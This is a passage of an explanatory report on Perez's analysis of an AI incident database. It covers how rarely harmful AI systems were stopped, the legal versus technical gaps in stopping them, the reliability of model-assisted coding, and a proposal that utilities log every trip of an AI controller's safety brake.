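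| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 |
| A company's own decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A built-in technical mechanism | 32 |

Nothing stopped the system in 80% of incidents. Built-in mechanisms, the closest category to a safety brake, accounted for 32 of the 241 stops, or 13%. Perez did not count withdrawing a system after the harm was complete as a stop. For example, in 2016 a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall in California and continued its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the incident counts as one without a stop.

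Perez also asked whether a stop was possible in each incident, and found none where it was impossible in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone had a means of stopping the system and didn't use it. In the other 632, something needed for a stop was missing. He classed what was missing as legal in 506 cases, meaning that the technology existed but nobody had the authority or duty to use it, and as technical in 126.

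The balance reverses for the incidents most like a failure of infrastructure:

| Incidents where a stop was possible but something was missing | Legal | Technical |
|---|---|---|
| All | 506 | 126 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| Autonomous systems | 5 | 30 |
| Autonomous systems that caused physical harm | 2 | 22 |

Here "autonomous" means that the system pursued a goal over several steps with little supervision. Perez's cases suggest that a law giving someone the power to stop an AI controller would often be of little use unless engineers had also built a way to stop it. The numbers are small, though, and not all of the cases are relevant. Of the 51 technical gaps involving physical harm, 24 concerned vehicles and robots, and 18 concerned chatbots and similar systems, mostly linked to self-harm or medical advice. Perez lists no separate category for power or water systems. He also made this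 breakdown after the fact, rather than to test a hypothesis he had registered in advance.

Autonomous systems were stopped in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for systems with no autonomy. Perez can't tell whether this is because people watch autonomous systems more warily or because those systems do more alarming things.

#### How reliable the coding is

Perez had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classify every incident using the same reports. Their classifications matched in 91% of incidents on whether AI was central to the harm, in 80% on what stopped the system, and in 60% on whether a stop was feasible.

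Some of that agreement is due to chance. If most incidents have no stop, two coders who nearly always answer "no stop" will usually agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more than chance would produce. The kappas were a modest 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32. For the question of what stopped the system, they imply that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 63% of incidents.

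Perez settled some disagreements by his own judgement and others by written rules. Where neither applied, he chose the answer less favourable to his argument. The opposite choice would have raised the share without a stop from 80% to about 86%. He also rechecked 24 deliberately difficult incidents on which the models had agreed and changed the answer for five, so two models can evidently make the same mistake.

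The finding that few incidents had a stop is therefore a fairly reliable description of the database. The split between legal and technical gaps is weaker, because Perez has no agreement figure for it. One of his rules also classed harms from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps. This rule affects the overall figure of 506 far more than the figures for physical harm.

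#### What the database leaves out

Most systems in the database produced false or harmful information and had no brake to fail, so the 80% is not the failure rate of safety brakes. The database also records things that went wrong. It accepts near misses, but journalists seldom report dangers that were stopped. If brakes at pumping stations stopped 99 dangers out of 100, and only the one they missed, a burst main, made the news, the database would contain that single incident and the brakes would appear never to work.

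Grid companies already report relay misoperations alongside total operations, but no comparable public record exists for brakes on AI controllers. Utilities could help create one by recording every brake trip, real or false, every danger the brake missed, and any change to the AI's model or instructions.
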